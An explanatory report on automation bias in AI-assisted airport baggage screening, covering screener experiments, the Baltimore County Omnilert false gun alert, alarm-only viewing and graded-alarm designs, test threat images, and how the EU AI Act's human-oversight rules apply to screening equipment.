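CASRA has run an experiment to find out how much a correct mark from APIDS improves detection, whether detection suffers when the software misses a threat, and whether screeners focus less when they use it. Airport screeners examined images of cabin bags while equipment recorded where they looked. When CASRA described the experiment in June 2025, it gave no sample size and said results would follow once the analysis was finished. In July 2026, its list of publications still contained no paper on the experiment.

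Older experiments offer partial answers because many of them, run before airports had APIDS, used a scripted aid that marked guns or knives in a similar way. With the aid tested by Chavaillaz and colleagues, certified screeners found more weapons but also raised more false alarms. A more accurate aid might help more. Goh's experiment with misplaced marks is an imperfect guide to misses, because a wrong mark draws the eye, whereas a miss by APIDS may leave the image unmarked. Rieger and colleagues found that people given advice searched less of a harmless bag, but they tested only novices.

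Eye tracking could show what goes wrong when a screener misses an unmarked knife. If screeners with APIDS look at the knife less often than screeners without it, the software has shortened their search. If both groups look at it equally often but those with APIDS more often judge it harmless, they are probably treating the lack of a mark as evidence that the knife is safe. An instruction to search the whole image might help with the first problem but would do little for the second.

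A screener who sees a correct mark on a gun can send the bag to secondary search at once, so a shorter look at that image is not a sign of carelessness. The useful comparison is between images without a mark.

### Explaining the software to screeners

If the software's errors cluster, telling screeners where should help. In *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025) tested the effect of such information by randomly giving 33 screeners either basic or detailed facts about APIDS. The screeners then took a knowledge test, tried to explain X-ray images on which the software had made correct and incorrect suggestions, and rated their trust in the software.

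People given the detailed facts did better on the knowledge test, but their explanations of the software's decisions were not detectably better and they did not report more trust in it. Within that group, those who like working with technology trusted the software more. The researchers suggest that detailed information may raise trust among such people and lower it among others.

With 16 or 17 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also measured explanations rather than weapon detection. Still, the result fits that of Chavaillaz and colleagues, whose students detected weapons no better after learning why an aid might frame harmless objects. Staufer and colleagues propose discussing examples of the software's decisions and letting screeners practise with it. Screeners would see its false alarms immediately during practice, but they would learn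 about its misses only if trainers pointed them out.

### A false gun alert in Baltimore County

Outside airports, similar software searches live video. The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, have used a system called Omnilert since 2023 to look for guns in footage from more than 7,000 cameras, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun*. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School after football practice. He told The Baltimore Banner that he had already put the empty bag in his pocket when police pulled up, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him.

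The school district published a timeline eight days later in Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | The district's director of school safety, its school safety manager and a school safety facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
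| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives |

Under the district's procedure, a cancelled alert requires no further action. Other staff receive alerts and cancellations only for their information. The alert had been cancelled 11 minutes before the principal, Kate Smith, called, but a district spokesperson acknowledged that she did not know this. The county police department had less excuse for not knowing, since one of the three people who reviewed the alert worked with the department.

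The police told reporters they were responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon", according to CNN. That description leaves out the software that raised the alert and the three people who rejected it. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes officers questioning the alert, so at least some of them knew or soon learned where the report came from.

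Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the false alert on the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen was holding it. Allen said police had shown him the image, and he told The Baltimore Banner that it looked like a bag of chips. The company declined to release the image. The reviewers rejected the alert in only about two minutes.

### Automation bias or failed communication

The software caused the police response, since nobody would otherwise have reported a student with a snack. But this was automation bias only if someone relied on the alert instead of checking for themselves. The reviewers checked the alert and overruled it. The officers who drove to the school had not seen the image, so they could not check it, and they had to take a report of a weapon seriously.

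The principal's call is the only step where automation bias is plausible. If she could have looked at the image but relied on the alert instead, she made a commission error. If she had only a notification that the system had detected a gun, she had nothing to check, and reporting it was a reasonable precaution. The district's timeline does not record whether she saw the image. Even if she did make an error, failed communication better explains why the police came. She did not know the alert had been cancelled, and she presumably would not have called if she had known that three people had rejected it.

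It also casts doubt on the district's and company's claim that the technology worked as intended. The claim is fair if it means that the software flags possible guns and people decide. But the district designed the process so that staff with no part in the decision received the alert before anyone had reviewed it, and could act on it without learning the outcome. This risk grows with the number of false alerts. If each of the 7,000 cameras produced one a year, the district would have to cancel about 19 a day, and each cancellation would have to reach everyone who had seen the alert.

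Superintendent Myriam Rogers defended the system, as Government Technology reported, and the district announced new training for staff. Allen is Black, and his family asked whether racial bias had played a part. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and rejected that explanation, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The district told The Baltimore Banner that the Inspector General's report supported its internal review. Withholding the alert from other staff until the reviewers had confirmed it probably would have prevented the incident. Training people to judge images better would not have, because the reviewers had judged this image correctly.

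## Design choices for AI assistance in screening

An airport that installs detection software has to decide whether screeners inspect every image or only the ones the software flags, an arrangement the industry calls alarm-only viewing or "image on alarm only". In either case, it also has to decide whether a flagged bag goes straight to secondary search or whether a screener may first cancel the alarm after viewing the image.

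### Who looks and who may cancel

The table shows estimates of how many threats out of 100 each combination would catch. The gun figures come from an invented case in which the software flags 90 guns, screeners confirm nine in ten of those alarms, and they find half of the guns that the software misses. The figures for bare explosives are based on the experiment by Hügli and colleagues, in which the best machine flagged 86 of 100 and screeners dismissed about half of those alarms, and on an assumption that screeners find 3 of the other 14. All the estimates are based on secondary search finding every threat sent to it, though real searches miss some.

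| Images that screeners inspect | May screeners cancel alarms? | Guns caught | Bare explosives caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Yes | 86 | 46 |
| All | No | 95 | 89 |
| Flagged only | Yes | 81 | 43 |
| Flagged only | No | 90 | 86 |

Letting screeners cancel alarms means 9 more guns and 43 more bare explosives are missed, compared with 5 more guns and 3 more bare explosives if screeners stop inspecting unflagged images.

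On-screen alarm resolution, in the first row, prevents commission errors and the needless searches they cause. Operators at San Francisco in the 1990s cancelled 29 in 30 false alarms this way. It also lets screeners dismiss correct alarms. Working screeners did so in several studies, dismissing about one in eight at San Francisco and around half in the later simulations with explosives. They should dismiss fewer correct alarms for guns, which are easier to recognise inside a frame, but they would still dismiss some, because certified screeners missed about 16% of weapons even when their aid flagged every one.

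The design in the second row combines an automated decision with screeners inspecting every image, but screeners cannot dismiss an alarm based on the image. This design gave the best detection in the 2018 experiments with professional screeners. It also leads to more searches of harmless bags, about five or six for each extra bomb caught in the laptop experiment.

Screeners still need to look at the flagged images under this arrangement. If a screener recognises a complete bomb, the airport has to treat it as an emergency instead of letting a colleague open the bag.

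The automated decision can still lead to omission errors, since screeners may search an unflagged image less thoroughly, though the evidence that professionals do this is weak. The cry-wolf effect may also shift to the person who opens the bags. Almost all the alarms that person handles are false, as they are for US officers at body scanners, so they may start to search carelessly. The simulations did not include bag searches, so they could not measure this.

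Alarm-only viewing prevents omission errors only in the trivial sense that screeners cannot neglect to check an image they never see. Weapons the software misses still get through. This makes little difference in the table, because the software misses few guns, but it matters much more for weapons the software often misses. Suppose the software flags only 20 of 100 weapons of some unusual type, and screeners who inspect every image find half of the rest. If every alarm leads to a search, screeners and software together catch 60. With alarm-only viewing, they catch at most 20.

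Whether people should keep inspecting unflagged images therefore depends mainly on who is carrying the weapon. A terrorist who has found out what the software misses would choose a weapon it is unlikely to detect, while a passenger who forgot about a pistol in a backpack did not choose it for that reason.

One argument for alarm-only viewing is that it concentrates attention. CATSA, the Canadian screening authority, expects officers to detect threats more consistently if they see only the higher-risk images. At the rates assumed earlier for gun-detection software, a screener who inspects every bag encounters a gun about once in 113,000 images, compared with about once in 1,250 for a screener who sees only gun alarms. Even the higher rate is far below the 1% at which laboratory searchers miss many targets. Test images would probably do more to keep screeners alert than the higher rate of real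 guns.

### Trials of alarm-only viewing

Alarm-only viewing is already routine for checked bags at US airports, according to NIST, the federal standards institute, and body scanners work in much the same way.

However, checked-bag screening is an imperfect guide to cabin-bag screening. Passengers cannot reach a gun or knife in the hold, so software for checked bags only has to find bombs. Software for cabin bags has to find every weapon a passenger could use on board, including types its developers never thought of.

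For years, officials have considered extending the practice to cabin bags. British government slides from a November 2019 workshop, published by ALERT (2019), a US research centre, list "image only on alarm" among possible next steps for cabin-bag scanners.

In a two-week US study at Las Vegas airport in 2021, officers reviewed every scan as usual, with software as a second set of "eyes". The study did not test alarm-only viewing, but Airport Improvement, a trade magazine, described a long-term vision in which officers inspect a bag only when the system finds an anomaly. The magazine reported no detection results.

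Europe is approaching alarm-only viewing in steps. In intersec's *Elevating Checkpoint Efficiency* (2023), Philo Daniel of Smiths Detection described three planned standards. Each would require better detection and a smaller share of random alarms than the one before. Random alarms send a bag to a person regardless of what the software finds. The eventual goal was for people to see only 15–20% of images.

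Both products on the July 2026 European list are at the first of these standards. ECAC gives that level for SeeTrue's software, and Security World Market reports it for Smiths Detection's software, which it describes as delivering "true alarm-only viewing". If the standards follow Daniel's outline, airports that use either product still have to show people a larger share of random images than the higher standards would require.

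Random alarms catch few of the weapons that the software misses. If screeners see 10% of unflagged images and find half of the guns in them, they catch one missed gun in 20. Random alarms are also a poor way to estimate how often the software fails. Suppose a large airport screens 50,000 bags a day and one unflagged bag in 1.1 million contains a gun. A 10% sample would include a missed gun about once in seven months, and a screener might not notice it. Random alarms are more useful for keeping screeners in practice, particularly if some of the images contain test threats.

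In January 2026, SeeTrue (2026) announced that some airports already used alarm-only viewing with its software and had seen immediate gains in throughput and efficiency. It named no airports and gave no figures. Checkpoints should move faster when people inspect fewer images, so these gains are not evidence that the software catches enough weapons.

In June 2026, CATSA was working with Canada's transport ministry toward an airport trial of alarm-only viewing, which it had already tested in the laboratory. CATSA has reported no results so far.

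Nobody appears to have published detection results from a working airport for alarm-only viewing of cabin bags, in which screeners see only the images that the software flags. An informative trial would need covert testers carrying weapons that are hard for the software to detect. Half the testers would go through alarm-only lanes and half through lanes where screeners see every image. The trial would need testers because ordinary passengers carry too few weapons for a comparison, and missed weapons go unrecorded.

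### Two-level and graded alarms

When software raises an alarm, screeners normally see a frame around the suspected object but not the software's confidence score. In 2023, CASRA collected information on ten companies' APIDS products. Most of the products could report their confidence in each alarm, but only a few companies displayed it by default. Most could also label the suspected object or colour its frame by type, although finer categories lead to more wrong labels.

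In theory, a graded alarm should help because it discards less information than a yes-or-no alarm. Zhou tested this in the subway-screening experiment. Each of the 18 students judged 100 images with each of three formats and had up to nine seconds per image. The aid was right 70% of the time for six students, 80% for another six, and 90% for the other six.

The two-level alarm displayed "Danger" or "Safe". The graded alarm also had "Warning" and "Possible safe" for images the aid was less certain about. The third format hid every "Safe" image and had the student recheck the rest. This is a form of alarm-only viewing, because the student could still reject an alarm, though Zhou calls it an automated decision. For each message, the table gives the share of images that contained a forbidden item, calculated from Zhou's settings.

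| Message | Aid right 70% of the time | Aid right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level: Danger | 50% | 79% |
| Two-level: Safe | 16% | 5% |
| Graded: Danger | 69% | 89% |
| Graded: Warning | 41% | 43% |
| Graded: Possible safe | 20% | 22% |
| Graded: Safe | 9% | 2% |

With the two-level alarm, students' sensitivity (d′) rose steadily with the aid's reliability, to about 2.8 when the aid was right 90% of the time. With the graded alarm, it rose between 70% and 80% reliability and then fell to 1.87 at 90%. That was lower than the aid's own 2.56 and close to the roughly 2.0 that Zhou thinks most of the students would have achieved alone. The two formats differed significantly only at 90% reliability.

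This drop is surprising, because the students could have done as well as the aid by treating "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe". Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused stress and confusion. But at 90% reliability, only 16 of every 100 images had a middle message. A d′ of 1.87 means at least 15 wrong answers per 100 images, roughly twice as many as a d′ of 2.8. If the students did no worse than before on the other 84 images, they must have got about half of the 16 wrong, which is no better than guessing. With six students at each level, one or two who misunderstood the messages could explain much of the drop.

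Zhou recommends graded alarms for less reliable software and two-level alarms or hidden images for more reliable software. The recommendation for less reliable software rests mainly on students' preferences, since their detection did not differ significantly between the formats when the software was 70% or 80% reliable. Zhou reports an overall effect of alarm format in the abstract but does not find one in the paper's analysis.

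Bartlett and McCarley, by contrast, found that the format of the advice made no difference. This held even in their dot task, where the aid was about as reliable as the one Zhou used when finding graded alarms harmful. Their analysis of that task covered 108 people, so it deserves more weight than a result from six, though sorting coloured dots is less like baggage screening than Zhou's task. Neither set of experiments found that a graded display improves detection. The harm at high reliability should be tested in a larger experiment before it influences design.

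It might be more useful to let the aid's confidence determine how a bag is handled than to have the screener interpret it. In Zhou's experiment, sending every bag that the 90% graded aid marked "Danger" to secondary search would have caught 24 of 30 forbidden items, with three needless searches. Screeners could then have concentrated on the other images. Threats are much rarer at an airport, so nearly all of those searches would be needless, but there would be fewer needless searches than if every weak alarm also led to a search.

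For the format with hidden images, Zhou analysed only trust, because d′ cannot be compared when images are hidden. Students with the 90% aid rated this format highest on all five aspects of trust, though only the difference in perceived reliability was significant. In interviews, those with the 70% aid called the format unacceptable. Their reluctance made sense, because their aid hid 9 of the 30 forbidden items in every 100 images. The 90% aid hid 3, so students using it could have found at most 27. The ratings show that people are willing to delegate to a reliable aid, but they don't measure how many items people would catch.

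### Explaining where the software fails

If screeners knew the software's weaknesses, they might trust it where it does well and search harder where it does not. Chavaillaz and colleagues tested a short version of this idea in their experiment with plausible and implausible alarms. All 120 students learned that the aid could be wrong, and half also read that it might mistake a harmless object for a weapon because the two looked alike.

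The explanation did not improve detection, change how often students agreed with the aid, or affect how much they trusted it. Students whose aid was right 91% of the time estimated its accuracy at about 71% on average, and the explanation made no detectable difference to such estimates.

Students who had read it were slower to report a weapon, taking 1.59 seconds compared with 1.37 for the others. Among students with the less reliable aid, those who had read it also took longer to clear a harmless bag, at 4.50 seconds compared with 3.54. That difference would add about 16 minutes over 1,000 harmless bags. With the more reliable aid, the slowdown on harmless bags was not significant.

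The one benefit was lower reported workload in the hardest condition, where the aid was unreliable and its false alarms made little sense.

This experiment is a weak test of explanations as a remedy for automation bias, because the text covered only false alarms and gave students no reason to search more carefully when the aid raised no alarm. The text was also brief and offered no practice. Chavaillaz and colleagues note that an explanation did raise trust in an earlier experiment with military target detectors, which had included feedback on performance. They recommend testing longer, interactive training with examples of the aid's errors. The CASRA experiment that gave 33 screeners facts about APIDS led to similar advice.

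Manufacturers told CASRA that their software detects items less well when other objects cover them or when they lie at certain angles. Long, pointed objects, such as the metal supports of a bag, can set off a false knife alarm. Computed tomography reduces the problems of angle and overlap but has lower spatial resolution.

Airports generally lack a miss rate for each of these situations. The makers that disclosed figures reported detection rates above 80%, and often above 90%, for almost all categories of item. Each maker tested its own selection of items, so even the averages are not comparable. A screener who hears that the software finds 90% of knives still does not know whether it finds a knife seen edge-on.

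### Judging before the alarm appears

Another option is to hide the software's output until the screener has decided about the bag. Radiologists using early computer aids for mammography were supposed to work in this order, reading the images by themselves before looking at the prompts. With the output hidden, a screener cannot take the lack of an alert as an all-clear while searching the bag.

The direct evidence from luggage searches is discouraging but limited. McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues found in 2003 that it made little difference whether advice came before or after the image. Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley also varied the timing, and people still used the aid inefficiently. But both studies measured how well people used the aid overall, so they might not have detected a change confined to the few threats the aid missed.

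The laptop experiment suggests how much judging first could help when electronics travel in trays. The lack of an alarm reduced screeners' detection of bombs the machine missed by at most about six percentage points, if those bombs were as hard to find as the others. Since the machine missed a quarter of all bombs, having screeners judge first would have raised overall detection by at most 1.5 points.

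Misplaced alarms are a better reason to try showing alarms only after the screener has searched the image. In the experiment with miscues, an explosives alarm on a harmless object lowered the chance of finding a knife in the same bag by an estimated 16 to 32 percentage points. If screeners had searched the whole image for knives before seeing the alarm, its frame would not have distracted them from that search.

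Screeners who judge a bag before seeing the alarm may be more likely to dismiss correct alarms. Having just declared the bag harmless, they would have to admit a mistake to accept the alarm, and may prefer to find a reason why it is false. If that happened often with bare explosives, where screeners already dismiss about half of correct alarms, the losses could easily exceed the gains.

If the software automatically sends every bag it flags to secondary search, whatever the screener thinks, the screener doesn't need to see the frame around the suspected item. The software could show the frame only to the colleague who opens the bag, who would then know where to begin. Screeners would still know that software was checking the same bags and might relax, so an airport would have to test whether they still search each image fully when the frame is hidden.

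### Test threats without a frame

Threat image projection can also give screeners experience of the software's misses, which are otherwise too rare to learn from. If the airport adds an unflagged test weapon to one image in 100, screeners will encounter a miss about that often, which makes searching unflagged images worthwhile.

The original bomb-detector tests trained a different skill. Maguire and Dunn, who evaluated image projection on the CTX-5000 for the FAA, wrote that screeners had to learn to tell harmless bags that set off the machine from real threats. At a checkpoint with APIDS, screeners must also search images the software hasn't flagged. If the software framed every test gun, screeners would come to believe that it never misses one.

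The evidence that unflagged tests (planted threats that the AI does not mark) would help comes from outside airports. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, planted targets raised the hit rate of students searching for letters. In a joystick experiment by Dixon and colleagues, an aid's misses mainly made students rely less on the absence of an alarm. These results suggest that unflagged tests would make screeners search harder without teaching them to ignore alarms, but neither experiment used X-ray images.

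The choice of test images would matter, because planted targets seem to help mainly with things that resemble them. An airport could run the software on its whole library of test images and select the ones in which it misses the weapon. Feedback should then show the screener both the weapon and the software's failure to frame it, so that the screener learns about the software as well as the weapon.

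These tests could also measure over-reliance on the job. The airport could show the same image of a weapon in a bag to two groups of screeners, one with the software running but not framing the weapon, and the other with the software switched off. If the first group missed the weapon more often, the software's failure to frame it caused the difference. The second group is the control that the laptop experiment lacked for packed bags. Test images vary in difficulty and some look artificial, but showing both groups the same images would keep those flaws from favouring either one.

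Under alarm-only viewing, unflagged tests could appear only among the random images. Screeners would then be practising a kind of search they no longer do on most bags.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses automation bias by name. Article 14 requires human oversight of AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. Paragraph 4(b) requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to enable the people who oversee it to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

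In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that Article 14 of the Act is, to their knowledge, the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they have several objections to how the Act deals with it.

The duty falls on the provider, but many causes of automation bias are outside the provider's control. A software company designs the display and writes the instructions. The deployer, which would be the organisation running the checkpoint, controls workload and much of the training. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles should be read together, so that deployers must also make their staff aware of it.

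The Act requires awareness of automation bias rather than fewer errors, so a provider could interpret it as an obligation to put a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier want providers to take measures that reduce the bias. Research on screeners partly supports this position, since neither of the experiments that gave people written information about an aid found a practical benefit. But neither experiment tested a warning about automation bias itself.

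Proving a violation would be difficult because a single wrong decision rarely shows that the person deferred to the machine, and repeating the situation as an experiment is expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert testimony. They also point out that in some fields, such as hiring, people disagree about what the correct decision would have been. Baggage screening is easier because a bag either contains a knife or does not. Test images could also supply the repeated comparisons a court would otherwise lack.

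Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that measures against automation bias may lead people to reject good advice. This risk is particularly serious in screening, where dismissals of correct alarms are much better documented than omission errors. A general warning not to trust the software could make screeners more likely to clear an explosive it has correctly flagged. Useful instructions would have to separate the two cases, so that screeners search an unflagged image as if there were no software but do not clear an explosives alarm just because the object looks harmless.

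### How far the Act reaches airport equipment

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to aviation security equipment. Regulation 300/2008, the basic EU law on civil aviation security, is one of the product laws listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems related to products under those laws from almost all of the Act, including Article 14. Baggage screening is also absent from Annex III, the Act's separate list of high-risk uses.

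Article 102 amends Regulation 300/2008 so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts detailed rules on the approval and use of security equipment that contains AI. Those requirements include Article 14 but not the deployers' duties in Article 26, which are in a different section of the Act.

The Commission must "take into account" automation bias when it writes rules for such equipment, which is a weaker duty than to "comply with" a requirement, and it decides what those rules require. They would naturally go in Implementing Regulation 2015/1998, which already governs when laptops may stay in bags. Until the Commission writes such a rule, a company selling APIDS to a European airport has no duty under Article 14(4)(b) to make screeners aware of automation bias.

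In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would amend the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The delay would make little difference to airport scanners, because Article 2(2) already exempts them from those duties.
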